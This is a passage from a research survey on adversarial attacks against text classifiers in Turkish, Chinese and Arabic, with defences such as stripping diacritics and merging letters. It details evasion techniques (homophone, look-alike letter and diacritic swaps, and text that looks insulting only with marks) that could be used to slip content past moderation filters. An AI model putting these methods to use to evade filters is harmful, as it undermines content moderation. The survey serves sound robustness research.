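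BITE needs a tagger for the language, and the tagger makes mistakes on the ungrammatical text that BITE is meant to handle. In "it could turns out even better", the tagger mistook *turns* for a singular noun, so BITE didn't separate the ending. Tan and colleagues also warn that the encoding makes text longer. In English, it adds at most one symbol per word, so it can never double the length of a text. The Turkish word *evlerimizden* would need three symbols after its base form if each suffix had its own.

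Using one symbol for each whole chain of suffixes would keep the text shorter, but Güler and Tantuğ found 20,368 chains in their corpus, and most of the rare ones would give a model little to learn from. When they trained word vectors on Turkish text split into lemmas and suffix chains, accuracy on news topics was 0.54 with the lemma vectors and 0.52 with an average of lemma and suffix vectors, compared with 0.92 for ordinary subword pieces. The experiment used fixed word vectors, so a model that reads the symbols in context might still do better.

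Newer tokenisers use a similar idea. *VerChol* (2026) lists several, including one for Turkish that combines morphological analysis, a step that restores sound changes, and ordinary subword pieces for words the analysis can't handle. *VerChol* also proposes a single design for many agglutinative languages, in which only the linguistic parts need replacing for each language. These tokenisers are designed for efficiency and better language modelling, but a stable stem would also be useful for defence.

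BITE alone doesn't stop synonym swaps, because *ev* and *konut* still have different base forms. Adding Wang and colleagues' synonym encoder after it could fix this. *Evlerimizden* and *konutlarımızdan* would both become the same code followed by the same symbols for plural, "our" and "from", and the encoder would have to group five lemmas instead of 420 strings. For Arabic, the encoder could leave out the gender of adjectives, which only repeats the gender of the noun, so that *kabīr* and *kabīra* would look the same. None of these studies tested this combination, and it would still depend on an analyser that can misparse a word with a well-placed misspelling.

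## How do attacks designed for English perform in other languages?

Few researchers have measured how attacks designed for English perform in other languages. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models, published from 2019 to 2024. English appeared in 97% of them. Sixteen of the 22 languages, including Turkish, each appeared in only one paper.

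The measurements that do exist are hard to interpret, because a low attack success rate may mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack can't write the language. Let $c$ be the share of texts for which the attack can produce an acceptable alteration, one that is grammatical and keeps the meaning. Let $v$ be the share of those texts on which the classifier then fails. If only acceptable alterations count, the success rate is

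$$S = c \cdot v.$$

An attack's success rate could be 30% because it can alter every text and the classifier fails on 30% of them, or because it can alter only a third of the texts and the classifier fails on 90% of those. In the second case, the classifier would be highly vulnerable to anyone who writes the language well, because that person could also alter the texts that the attack can't.

A classifier can also look robust because it is bad at the task. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested LLaMA 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on sentence pairs where the first may imply the second, contradict it or do neither. Its accuracy in Thai was 34%, about what guessing would give, because it nearly always answered that the first sentence implied the second. Replacing words did less damage in Thai than in French or Spanish, since a model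 that gives the same answer whatever it reads won't change that answer when a word is swapped for a synonym.

Guessing can't explain another result from the same study. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, answered questions about short passages after a BERT model for each language had replaced 30% of the words. On a scale from 1 to 5, the score fell from 4.94 to 3.88 in English and from 4.61 to 3.52 in Turkish, but only from 4.74 to 4.13 in Thai. Gemini may handle altered Thai unusually well, or the attack may have changed fewer words in Thai. Thai has no spaces between words, so an attack that looks for spaces would find little to replace. Counting the words that actually changed in each language would help decide between these explanations.

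### TextFooler in 70 languages

Lent ran TextFooler in 70 languages, most of which nobody had tested in this way before. This meant changing four parts of the attack:

- **Stop words.** Most of the languages have no ready-made list, so the attack may replace any word.
- **Synonyms.** Lent replaced the English-only counter-fitted vectors with fastText vectors, which exist for 157 languages, and lowered the minimum similarity from 0.7 to 0.6.
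- **Grammar.** Lent found part-of-speech taggers for only 45 of the 70 languages and left this check out.
- **Meaning.** Most of the languages have no sentence encoder, so the attack keeps the first replacement that changes the label instead of choosing the one closest to the original.

Multilingual encoders can fill the last gap for some languages. *destroR* (2025), for example, uses one called LaBSE for Bangla.

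The classifiers sorted short texts by topic. SIB-200 contains sentences from Wikimedia sites on seven topics, and Taxi1500 contains Bible verses on six. An English text in SIB-200 has 21 words on average, compared with 215 in an IMDB review, so an attacker has far fewer words to try changing. Lent trained each classifier on only 701 or 860 texts, and attacked an average of 134 texts that it had labelled correctly.

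The table gives success rates on SIB-200 for six of Lent's eight models. Goldfish is a family of small models that each cover one language, and the other models each cover 100 or more. The averages include only the 45 languages that every model had seen in training. The number of languages with taggers is also 45, by coincidence. "Low", "medium" and "high" refer to how much text and how many language tools exist for a language.

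| Model | TextFooler: low | Medium | High | Translation: low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 5 MB of text | 84% | 90% | 77% | 37% | 36% | 33% |
| Goldfish, 1 GB of text | 50% | 45% | 34% | 15% | 17% | 12% |
| mBERT | 57% | 50% | 45% | 34% | 23% | 14% |
| XLM-R base | 44% | 41% | 29% | 14% | 15% | 11% |
| XLM-R large | 39% | 34% | 26% | 13% | 15% | 11% |
| Glot500 | 42% | 45% | 33% | 14% | 14% | 11% |

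For XLM-R large, the attack success rate rose from 26% in high-resource languages to 39% in low-resource ones. Accuracy on unaltered text doesn't explain this, since it was 88% or 89% in all three groups. When Lent averaged over every low-resource language that XLM-R large was trained on, the success rate was 53%, but accuracy on unaltered text was also lower, at 79%.

These resource groups are a poor guide to grammar. Arabic, Chinese and Japanese count as high-resource alongside English, while Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Korean are in the middle group. The low-resource group has only eight entries. Two are Norwegian and use the same test texts, and the other six are Kyrgyz and five languages of India.

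Weak attacks could also account for part of the gap. Two of the seven high-resource languages, Chinese and Japanese, lack spaces between words, as Thai does. If the success rate were 10% in each of these two, the other five would average about 32%, close to the medium-resource group's 34%. The rates do vary more within the high-resource group (standard deviation 0.11) than within the medium-resource group (0.05). The attack may have failed in Chinese or Japanese, but an average over seven such different languages isn't enough to tell.

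The pattern also disappears on the Bible verses, where TextFooler's success rate against XLM-R large was 58% for low-resource languages, 64% for medium-resource languages and 58% for high-resource languages. The greater vulnerability of low-resource languages on SIB-200 evidently depends partly on the texts.

Lent also tried a machine translation attack, which translates a text into Zulu and back. It was much less successful than TextFooler, and Lent concludes that tests based on translation may underestimate the threat. This is plausible, but the comparison favours TextFooler because the translation attack produces only one version of the text, without querying the classifier.

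To check the altered texts, Lent asked one native or highly proficient speaker of each of eight languages to judge ten pairs of original and altered sentences. The languages were English, Chinese, Hindi, Hungarian, Bengali, Danish, Haitian Creole and Norwegian. They judged that 75 of the 80 altered sentences (93.75%) still fit the original label, but that only 29 (36.25%) were both fluent and grammatical. Of the rest, 25 were only awkward, 13 were only ungrammatical and 13 were both.

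More than half of the altered sentences contained no synonym swap. The speakers classed 25% of the changes as typing errors and 32.5% as "other", which included wrong cases, wrong verb forms, stray symbols and antonyms. The wrong forms fit what Güler and Tantuğ found with fastText in Turkish. Lent's success rates therefore measure resistance to a mixture of synonyms, misspellings and bad inflections. If only fluent and grammatical sentences counted, and their share was the same in every language, the 39% success rate for XLM-R large would fall to about 14%. An attack with better checks might find acceptable replacements for some of the excluded sentences.

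The 93.75% is encouraging, but topic labels are easy to preserve. Changing "won" to "lost" doesn't change the topic of a sentence about football, but a similar change may turn a positive film review negative. The question was also indirect, because the speaker judged whether the changes could lead a reasonably trained classifier away from the correct topic instead of choosing a topic for the altered text.

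### Why did every attack struggle in Arabic?

In *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) attacked two multilingual classifiers. One classified Amazon reviews in English, German, French and Spanish, and the other classified the sentiment of tweets in those languages and Arabic.

Roth and colleagues adapted two of their attacks, mBAE and mCLARE, from English ones by replacing the English models inside them with multilingual ones and removing the rules about stop words and parts of speech. mBAE hides a word and uses multilingual BERT to predict a replacement, and mCLARE can also insert a word or merge two.

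Their third attack rewrites the whole sentence. They first trained mT5, a multilingual text generator, to paraphrase. They then trained it to fool the classifier, rewarding it for lowering the classifier's confidence, keeping the meaning and staying in the original language. The language reward was necessary because without it, the German review "Super, hilft schnell" ("Great, helps quickly") became "Solch ein ayuda!", which is half Spanish.

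Roth and colleagues tried to measure $c \cdot v$ in the formula by counting an attack as successful only if it changed the label and passed automatic tests of similarity, fluency and language. The results were fairly similar across languages except in Arabic, where all three attacks were less successful.

Roth and colleagues suggest several reasons. Arabic is highly inflected and differs in structure from the other four languages, so what the attacks learn from those languages may not carry over. The models used in the attacks were also trained on less Arabic. Finally, multilingual BERT splits Arabic words inefficiently, so the researchers suggest using a dedicated Arabic model or Farasa, a program that separates Arabic words into their parts.

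These reasons all concern the attack, and there is little sign that the classifier was especially robust in Arabic. It was built on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of multilingual BERT, so it was probably weak in Arabic in the same way the attacks were.

The experiment can't show how much of the problem comes from Arabic grammar, because the paraphrase collection had about 6,500 usable examples in Arabic and 158,000 in English. Roth and colleagues repeated or removed pairs until each language had 100,000, but repetition adds no new ways to rephrase a sentence. However, this shortage affected only the generator, and mBAE and mCLARE did badly in Arabic without using the paraphrases.

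The Arabic test set was also small, with about 200 tweets. At a success rate of 30%, for example, sampling error alone would be about six percentage points in either direction. The small sample makes the Arabic result imprecise but doesn't bias it downward.

The quality tests could lower the attacks' success rate in Arabic. Roth and colleagues used the same fluency threshold for every language, so if their multilingual scoring model generally gives Arabic lower scores, the threshold would reject good Arabic sentences. They noticed a related effect in German, where the mBAE and mCLARE attacks did worse partly because the texts were shorter, so a single odd word lowered the fluency score more.

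The tests also let bad alterations through. For example, mCLARE changed "I love that it keeps the wine cold" to "I not love that it keeps the wine cold". This scored 0.96 for similarity, above the threshold of 0.6, and passed the other two tests. The classifier changed its answer to negative, which was correct because the new sentence is negative. Comparing how often labels changed in each language before and after the quality tests were applied would show whether the attacks failed to affect the Arabic classifier or failed to produce Arabic that passed the tests.

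### Rebuilding the attack for Chinese

Chinese has better tools than most languages, so Liu and colleagues could replace the English parts of the attack instead of dropping them. After Jieba splits the text into words, one version takes the five most similar words from HowNet as possible replacements. Another hides a word and uses XLM-R to predict a replacement, which can be several characters long. Both versions leave stop words unchanged.

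For comparison, Liu and colleagues built two attacks that have no English counterpart. One replaces a character with a homophone (a character with the same pinyin spelling), and the other replaces it with one that shares part of its shape. A composite attack tries all four kinds of replacement at each word. An optional check uses a multilingual sentence encoder to reject any altered text whose similarity to the original is 0.9 or less.

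They attacked 500 online shopping reviews, which a BERT classifier labeled positive or negative, and 500 news items, which a RoBERTa classifier sorted by topic. Both classifiers were about 90% accurate on unaltered text. Four volunteers rated 30 altered texts from each attack for meaning and fluency on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the attacks' success rates with and without the similarity check, and the ratings for reviews that passed the check.

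| Attack | Reviews: no check | With check | News: no check | With check | Meaning (reviews) | Fluency (reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet synonyms | 81.2% | 56.5% | 74.9% | 75.0% | 2.94 | 2.69 |
| XLM-R predictions | 53.7% | 48.0% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Homophones | 74.1% | 49.6% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 4.44 | 4.31 |
| Similar shapes | 43.2% | 31.0% | 60.2% | 59.8% | 3.75 | 3.31 |
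| All four combined | 96.0% | 87.5% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 3.13 | 2.94 |

HowNet was the most successful single attack on reviews, but it also produced the worst text. Liu and colleagues explain that the classifiers cope with common synonyms, so the attack usually succeeds with distant ones. In a news item about a Japanese animator, for example, it replaced the word for "director" with one for the lead player in a musical ensemble. As a classifier gets better at handling real synonyms, a growing share of the attacks still counted as successes in testing will rely on bad replacements.

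XLM-R's predictions read more smoothly but can reverse the meaning. In a hotel review, "there is no Wi-Fi" turned into "use Wi-Fi", and the label changed from negative to positive. A language model predicts words that fit the sentence, and a word's opposite often fits as well as its synonym.

Homophones got the best ratings for meaning on both datasets, with 4.43 on news. But XLM-R's predictions were the most fluent on news, at 3.90 compared with 3.57 for homophones. Homophone swaps were occasionally wrong because the attack chose the wrong pronunciation for a character that had more than one.

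The similarity check made a large difference on reviews and almost none on news. On news, the share of words changed also stayed about the same, so the check must have rejected very little. *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres* (Lepekhin and Sharoff, 2021) also found that the check had little effect when TextFooler was run on classifiers that sort texts into genres such as news, fiction and reviews. Lowering the similarity threshold from 0.84 to 0, which switches off the check, raised the share of English texts attacked successfully only from 32.9% to 33.5%.

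The Chinese attacks also changed a much larger share of each text than TextFooler did in English. Even with the check, they changed between 28% and 38% of the words in the reviews and between 37% and 50% in the news items. Jin and colleagues needed to change only about 6% of the words in IMDB reviews. The comparison isn't exact because IMDB reviews are long, but changing a third of the words in a text is hardly a slight alteration.

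Liu and colleagues then tried adversarial training on the review classifier, using the successful alterations from 1,000 training reviews. With the similarity check, the success rate fell from 56.5% to 43.3% for HowNet, from 49.6% to 35.9% for homophones and from 87.5% to 60.3% for the composite attack. The rate for similar shapes had the largest relative fall, 49%, from 31.0% to 15.7%. Even after this training, the composite attack still succeeded on most reviews. Liu and colleagues don't report how the training affected accuracy on unaltered reviews, which fell sharply in the English experiment by Morris and colleagues.

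### Separating a robust classifier from a weak attack

A fair comparison between languages has to use the same constraints in each, since different constraints can mislead even within English. TextFooler had seemed to search better than an earlier attack, but *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) compared the two under the same constraints and showed that TextFooler's advantage had come from applying constraints leniently.

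Lepekhin and Sharoff came closer to a matched comparison than most studies. They attacked English and Russian classifiers built on the same model, with ten genres in each language, and took synonyms from fastText in both. When TextFooler considered 15 neighbours per word, it succeeded on 32.9% of the English texts and 47.4% of the Russian ones. It did better in Russian even though Russian is much more heavily inflected than English, which should have made the altered texts harder to write.

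Part of this gap comes from the counting method. The attack tries only texts that the classifier labels correctly, and the Russian classifier was right more often, so the attack had more texts to try. Bad grammar may explain some of the rest. Even in English, the attack changed "you should also try" to "you need also trying", and Russian has many more word forms to get wrong. Inflection can therefore lower or raise the success rate, depending on the grammar check. A strict check rejects most candidates, while a loose one lets ungrammatical sentences count as successes.

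A study could separate the explanations by using the same sentences in every language, as in SIB-200, with the same limits on the share of words changed and the number of queries to the classifier. Fluent speakers would then reword the sentences by hand, using the classifier's outputs to guide their changes, as an automatic attack does. Their success rate would estimate $v$, because they can always write an acceptable sentence.

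Other speakers would rate a random sample of the automatic attack's candidates to estimate $c$. The sample has to include candidates that didn't change the label, because rating only the successful ones could make the attack look less capable than it is. The HowNet results suggest that successful alterations can be worse than the typical candidate. If both the automatic attack and the human writers fail to fool the classifier, it is probably robust, but if only the human writers succeed, the automatic attack is weak.

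An easier check is to run the attack on a classifier known to be fragile. In Lent's results, TextFooler succeeded against the smallest Goldfish models 84% of the time in low-resource languages, so it was clearly changing the texts enough to affect a classifier. But a fragile classifier may also fail on random noise, so this check can't replace asking speakers of the language. None of the three studies compared its attacks with rewordings by human writers.

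### Does each language need its own attack?

Liu and colleagues are optimistic that their procedure will work in other languages, since most of its parts have equivalents in those languages. Lent's results offer some support, because a version of TextFooler without most of its checks still changed many labels across a wide range of languages. *DetectRL-X* (2026) provides similar evidence from a related task. It tested detectors of machine-written text against eight kinds of alteration, and their average F1 score under attack varied little between languages, from 41.1% in Russian to 46.8% in Chinese.

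But in the same test, scores varied more between attacks in Chinese and Arabic, with a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, compared with about 20 in the Indo-European languages. *DetectRL-X* attributes this to greater linguistic complexity. Another possible cause is that the tools used to alter the text were less consistent in Chinese and Arabic. In either case, a classifier with a good average score can still fail against a particular attack.

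Roth and colleagues conclude from their results that Arabic may need attacks designed specifically for it. Liu and colleagues write that other languages will need their own kinds of replacement, just as Chinese needed replacements based on the sounds and shapes of its characters.

Their composite attack suggests how much a synonym attack can miss. If the four separate attacks had all broken the same reviews, combining them would have achieved no more than the best one, 56.5%. If each had broken reviews independently of the others, together they would have reached

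$$1 - (1-0.565)(1-0.480)(1-0.496)(1-0.310) \approx 92\%.$$

The actual figure was 87.5%, much closer to what independence would predict. Some of the gain may come from mixing several kinds of replacement in one review, which none of the separate attacks could do.

An English attack adapted with local resources is often enough to show that a classifier is vulnerable, provided that speakers of the language check the altered texts, because one valid failure is sufficient proof. Showing that a classifier is safe requires a test that includes the changes that people who write the language would think of. For example, a company that tested Liu and colleagues' review classifier only with HowNet synonyms would have expected attackers to succeed a little over half the time, but an attacker who also made substitutions based on sound and shape could cause it to misclassify seven out of eight reviews.

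## How vulnerable are Arabic classifiers, and what protects them?

Roth and colleagues' multilingual attacks worked poorly in Arabic, but attacks designed for Arabic work much better. One adds only optional vowel marks to tweets, without changing any letters. It reduced the accuracy of AraBERT, a widely used Arabic version of BERT, from 94% to 2%. A simple cleaning step that AraBERT's developers recommend should undo this attack completely. Other changes are harder to undo because cleaning them up would also remove differences that matter to readers.

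### What an attacker can change

The Arabic alphabet has 28 letters, but *Open Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Classical and Modern Standard Arabic* (2025) counts 36 characters by including variants, such as the forms of hamza (the sign for a glottal stop), plus eight diacritics. Writers normally leave the diacritics out, so an attacker can add some without changing the letters. Correct diacritics only show the pronunciation that readers would have supplied anyway.

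Many Arabic letters share a basic shape and differ only in their dots. In the middle of a word, ب (*b*), ت (*t*), ث (*th*), ن (*n*) and ي (*y*) all look like the same small tooth with different dots. Changing the dots can produce a misspelling or a different word. For example, بيت (*bayt*, "house") and بنت (*bint*, "girl") differ only in the dots of the middle letter. The verbs يكتب (*yaktub*, "he writes"), تكتب (*taktub*, "she writes") and نكتب (*naktub*, "we write") differ only in the dots of the first letter.

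Attackers can also exploit clitics and agreement. Swapping an attached conjunction such as *wa-* ("and") changes the written form of the next word. Adding one letter to an adjective often breaks its agreement with the noun in definiteness, number or gender.

Written Arabic also varies. News and books use Modern Standard Arabic, while people often post online in their own dialect, which has no standard spelling. This makes the language tools that attacks and defences rely on less accurate. *Towards a robust deep learning framework for Arabic sentiment analysis* (Radman and Duwairi, 2024) cites a test of a leading tool for tagging parts of speech and finding lemmas, which scored 96% on both tasks in Modern Standard Arabic but only about 72% and 64%, respectively, in Gulf Arabic.

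### From broken agreement to synonyms

Basemah Alshemali and Jugal Kalita made the first of these attacks in 2019. They added letters to adjectives so that they no longer agreed with their nouns. This caused two older types of neural network to misclassify sentiment.

*Character-level Adversarial Examples in Arabic* (Alshemali and Kalita, 2021) sorts letters that learners of Arabic confuse into 13 groups. Its attack finds the most important word in a text and replaces one letter of that word with another from the same group. On book reviews, this single change reduced the accuracy of an LSTM from 80% to 54.5% and that of a convolutional network from 82% to 61.1%. On news articles, which averaged 275 words, a BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 67.5%.

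The attack rejects any swap that produces a real word, so a reader can usually tell which word the writer meant. The LSTM and the convolutional network have vocabularies made up only of whole words, so for them the attack amounts to deleting the most important word. Changing five words instead of one reduced their accuracy by only another four to six points.

Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2024), in *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, carried out the first study of synonym attacks in Arabic. Their method follows TextFooler, but AraBERT suggests the replacements, and Arabic or multilingual models check grammar and meaning. They attacked AraBERT classifiers on two datasets and then retrained the classifiers with the successful alterations:

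| Texts | Before attack | Under attack | Under attack, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect posts, three sentiment labels | 90.55% | 63.62% | 65.69% |
| Hotel reviews, four grades | 88.59% | 73.90% | 76.51% |

Each of these figures is the mean of the classifier's prediction scores on 1,000 texts, although Alshahrani and colleagues call them accuracies. AraBERT's ordinary accuracy on the dialect posts was 86%. The gap between mean score and ordinary accuracy was much larger for their convolutional network on hotel reviews, at 32% and 75%.

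This affects the conclusion that AraBERT is more vulnerable than the older networks. On the dialect posts, AraBERT's mean score fell by 27 points and the older networks' by about six. But the attack changed AraBERT's label on 26% of the posts, the LSTM's on 25% and the convolutional network's on 30%, so by that measure the three were about equally vulnerable. On hotel reviews, the attack changed 51% of AraBERT's labels, though some of the word swaps, such as "good" to "excellent", changed the grade the review deserved.

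Adversarial training may have helped so little because the classifier saw few altered texts. If Alshahrani and colleagues used only the successful attacks from this experiment, they added about 260 altered posts to a dataset of 50,000.

### Six kinds of change against five classifiers

In the broadest test so far, *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) trained five classifiers to label tweets positive or negative, using about 16,000 tweets in standard Arabic and dialects. AraBERT had been pretrained mainly on standard Arabic, MARBERT on tweets that included many dialects, and CAMeLBERT on classical, standard and dialectal Arabic. The other two were multilingual BERT and XLM-T, a multilingual model pretrained on Twitter.

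Alajmi and colleagues attacked these classifiers in six ways:

- The diacritics attack inserts vowel marks.
- The look-alike attack replaces letters with visually similar ones.
- The sound-based attack changes letters to imitate dialect spellings.
- The synonym attack replaces important words with AraBERT's suggestions.
- The conjunction attack replaces connecting words with others of similar meaning.
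- The paraphrase attack rewrites the sentence using AraT5, an Arabic text generator.

Each pair of numbers in the table gives the accuracy (%) under attack before and after adversarial training.

| Model | Unaltered | Diacritics | Look-alike letters | Sound-based spelling | Synonyms | Conjunctions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94 | 2 → 23 | 0 → 21 | 91 → 93 | 81 → 87 | 36 → 49 | 14 → 52 |
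| MARBERT | 99 | 94 → 96 | 86 → 90 | 97 → 99 | 60 → 84 | 97.5 → 99 | 14 → 62 |
| CAMeLBERT | 95 | 15 → 30 | 17 → 34 | 64 → 78 | 71 → 86 | 73.5 → 81 | 22 → 67 |
| Multilingual BERT | 87 | 45 → 56 | 48 → 57 | 65 → 80 | 48 → 71 | 83 → 86 | 28 → 61 |
| XLM-T | 94 | 65 → 73 | 73 → 79 | 80 → 88 | 50 → 78 | 55 → 76 | 11 → 48 |

AraBERT's 2% accuracy means that, for almost every tweet, the attack found marks that reversed the model's answer. If the marks had only made the tweets unreadable to AraBERT, it would have been right about half the time by guessing between the two labels. Alajmi and colleagues tailored the altered tweets to each model, except in the paraphrase attack, so marks added by an ordinary writer would probably do less harm.

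The look-alike result needs more caution because the attack altered nearly a third of each tweet when it reduced AraBERT to 0%, whereas Alshemali and Kalita changed one letter in a whole review. It isn't clear that a person could still read the altered tweets easily.

No model was the most robust to every kind of change. MARBERT withstood changes to letters and marks far better than AraBERT, perhaps because it was trained on noisy tweets, but it fell to 60% when words were replaced with synonyms. AraBERT did best against synonyms, possibly because it was also used to generate them, so they tended to be words it already treated as similar.

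AraBERT's vulnerability to changed conjunctions may partly be a vulnerability to misspelling. In Alajmi and colleagues' printed example, the attack replaces one word for "who" with another, الذي, but misspells it with a doubled *l*. The sound-based attack is also a weaker test of dialect handling than its description suggests, since the printed example adds a hamza to one word and a silent alif to another without changing any vocabulary. CAMeLBERT fell to 64% under such changes even though its training data included dialects.

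The paraphrase figures are the hardest to interpret. All five models received the same paraphrases, so tailoring the attack to each model can't explain why they scored between 11% and 28%, well below chance. Many paraphrases may have reversed the sentiment, or Alajmi and colleagues may have kept only those that had already fooled some classifier. They used a version of AraT5 built for summarising, which can drop important words. In their example, "The friend is the one who comforts you in times of hardship" became "The friend in times of hardship". If many labels no longer fit the paraphrases, the large gains from adversarial training are also doubtful, because the classifiers would have been learning to give wrong answers.

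Averaged over the five models, adversarial training recovered 61% of the accuracy lost to synonyms and 58% of that lost to sound-based spelling, but only 23% each for diacritics and look-alike letters. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered tweets by one or two points and lengthened training by 25% to 40%.

### Would removing the marks undo the attack?

The tweets contained no diacritics before the attack, so there is a simple alternative to adversarial training. Let $s$ be a function that removes all diacritics. An original tweet $x$ has none, so $s(x) = x$. The attack only inserts marks, so removing them from the altered tweet $x'$ gives back the original, $s(x') = x$. If the classifier $F$ always receives the stripped text, then

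$$F(s(x')) = F(x).$$

This holds whichever marks the attacker chooses, even if the attacker knows about the defence. Stripping the marks should therefore bring AraBERT from 2% back to exactly 94%, and CAMeLBERT from 15% back to 95%. Adversarial training raised them only to 23% and 30%.

AraBERT's software already includes this step. Its documentation, aubmindlab's *AraBERTv2 / AraGPT2 / AraELECTRA*, recommends running a preprocessing function on any dataset before training or testing. By default, the function removes the eight common diacritics and the tatweel, a stroke that stretches a word without changing it. An attacker could insert the tatweel in the same way as diacritics.

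Alajmi and colleagues cleaned the tweets before altering them, and their cleaning did not remove diacritics, so the inserted marks reached the classifiers. A real system cleans the text after the attacker writes it. The 2% is a fair warning to anyone who runs AraBERT without the recommended function, but it is weak evidence about systems that use the function.

The marks probably do so much damage because they were rare in the models' training data. *The Interplay of Variant, Size, and Task Type* (2021), which introduced CAMeLBERT, removed diacritics from the training text but did not set the tokeniser to strip them from new text. *AraT5* (2021) also removed them from its training data. If a BERT tokeniser has no piece for a character, it can replace the whole word with an "unknown" token, so one added mark could hide a word from the model. MARBERT's small drop, from 99% to 94%, suggests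 that the marks did reach the model but it could usually recognise words despite them.

Stripping diacritics has no effect on tweets without them, but it can remove information from other texts. Writers sometimes add a single mark to resolve an ambiguity. The letters درس can mean *darasa*, "he studied", or *darrasa*, "he taught", and a mark for the doubled *r* shows that the second is meant. *A Novel Dialect-Aware Framework for the Classification of Arabic Dialects and Emotions* (2025) normalises diacritics so that the model can group similar words, despite a minor loss of accuracy. The loss would matter more for religious texts, poetry and children's books, which often carry full diacritics.

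An attacker could also write something that looks insulting with the marks but harmless without them. A filter that strips the marks would leave only the ambiguous letters, so human moderators should see the original text even if the classifier receives the stripped version.

The list of marks to remove also has to be complete. aubmindlab's function removes eight marks, but not the small raised alif that careful writers put in هٰذا, "this". Because the function also puts spaces around characters that are not letters or digits, a raised alif could split a word in two. A safer version would remove every such mark first.

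### Can merging letters undo misspellings?

Many Arabic systems also merge variants of a letter. Radman and Duwairi replace the different forms of alif with a plain alif, and *tāʾ marbūṭa* (ة), the usual feminine ending, with *h* (ه). They do this because AraVec, the set of word vectors they use, contains only the merged forms.

Merging letter variants undoes swaps between them, such as the hamza swap in Alajmi and colleagues' sound-based example, but it doesn't remove the extra alif that the same attack added. It also helps little against swaps of look-alike letters. Nine of Alshemali and Kalita's 13 groups contain letters that differ mainly in their dots, and a tenth pairs *k* with *l*. The remaining three involve variants, but merging doesn't fully cover them. AraVec turns ؤ, a *w* that carries a hamza, into a separate hamza, so replacing a plain *w* with ؤ still changes the classifier's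 input.

The usual merging rules already make some different words identical, such as كتابة (*kitāba*, "writing") and كتابه (*kitābuhu*, "his book"). Ignoring all dots would undo most look-alike attacks, but it would also merge "house" with "girl" and "he writes" with "we write".

A better approach might be to ignore the dots only when looking for a correction. When a word is not in the dictionary, the system would find all the words with the same undotted shape and use the context to choose among them. This suits Alshemali and Kalita's attack, which always produces non-words. An attacker who knew about the defence could switch to real words, such as by changing "he writes" to "we write" in a review without changing the sentiment. The corrector would miss this, but the classifier would at least receive an ordinary word from its training data.

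None of these Arabic studies tested spelling correction as a defence, and informal text would make it difficult. Many dialect words are missing from standard dictionaries, and a corrector might replace them with other words. Radman and Duwairi cite an estimate that a third of the standard Arabic words online are misspelled, so a corrector would often change texts that nobody had attacked.

Sound-alike letters raise the same difficulty. *Adversarial examples in Arabic language* (Laatyaoui and Saber, 2026) describes an attack based on common spelling mistakes. In the most important words, the attack swaps a plain consonant with its emphatic counterpart, which speakers pronounce with the back of the tongue raised. The pairs are *s* and *ṣ*, *d* and *ḍ*, and *t* and *ṭ*. If a word contains none of these letters, the attack adds an alif at the end.

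On book reviews, the attack reduced accuracy from 74.08% to 71.84% when it changed one word, 70.86% with two and 69.23% with five. Changing one word thus fooled the classifier on only about 3% of the reviews it had labelled correctly. Choosing that word at random instead of by importance roughly halved the drop in accuracy.

The small effect doesn't show that Arabic classifiers resist such mistakes, because Laatyaoui and Saber built their classifier on an English BERT. This also explains its modest accuracy on unaltered reviews. An English model has few Arabic pieces in its vocabulary and probably processes Arabic almost letter by letter, so one wrong letter changes little of its input. Of the 696 altered reviews that fooled the English BERT, 219 (31%) also fooled a version of AraBERT, an Arabic model.

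Laatyaoui and Saber also compared their attack with a look-alike attack that made the same number of changes. The look-alike attack reduced accuracy further, to 69.8%. Native speakers, who had 15 seconds for each review, noticed 52% of the look-alike changes and 44% of the sound-alike ones. With only 50 reviews of each kind, that gap could easily be due to chance. In the sound-alike attack, the added alif went unnoticed in 69% of cases and the swapped letters in 33%.

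Merging the sound-alike pairs would undo the swaps, but it would also make *sayf*, "sword", identical to *ṣayf*, "summer". Removing every final alif would be worse, because the letter often marks grammatical distinctions, such as that between كتبا (*katabā*, "the two of them wrote") and كتب (*kataba*, "he wrote").

### Does splitting off clitics help?

Antoun, Baly and Hajj (2020), in *AraBERT*, used the program Farasa to split words into stems, prefixes and suffixes before training one version of the model. Without splitting, the vocabulary needs separate entries for *kitāb*, "book", and *al-kitāb*, "the book". Roth and colleagues suggested using Farasa to improve their attacks.

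On unaltered text, splitting made little difference to sentiment classification. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.8 points on four of the five datasets and fell by 0.1 on the other. Splitting did more harm when the task was to find the names of people and places, lowering the F1 score from 84.2 to 81.9. Antoun and colleagues think this happened because the label for the start of a name often ended up on an attached prefix instead of the name itself.

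For defence, the main benefit would be that synonym lists and stop-word lists could match the separated parts of a word.

Splitting doesn't protect against changes to letters or marks. Alajmi and colleagues ran Farasa on their tweets, and AraBERT still fell to 2% and 0%. The splitter may even add a weakness, since one altered letter could change where it cuts the word. *Pre-trained Transformer-Based Approach for Arabic Question Answering* (2021) reports that, even without an attacker, Farasa split the same material differently in answers and in the passages that contained them. None of these studies attacked the same model with and without splitting, so the overall effect on robustness is unknown.

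### How should adversarial training use the altered texts?

Radman and Duwairi compared three ways of training on altered text. They used seven small neural networks that labelled book reviews positive or negative. Their attack has full access to the network and uses the gradient $\nabla_x L$, the direction in which changing the word vectors $x$ most increases the error $L$. It moves the vectors by

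$$\delta = \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert}\, \nabla_x L,$$

a step as long as $x$ itself. It then replaces each word with whichever of its ten nearest neighbours in AraVec is closest to the new position.

The first training scheme uses only altered reviews. The second also shifts the network's internal weights in the direction that increases the error, trains the network from there, and then removes the shift. The aim is a network whose answers don't depend on very exact weights. The third scheme adds the unaltered reviews to the second. The LSTM had these accuracies on the test reviews:

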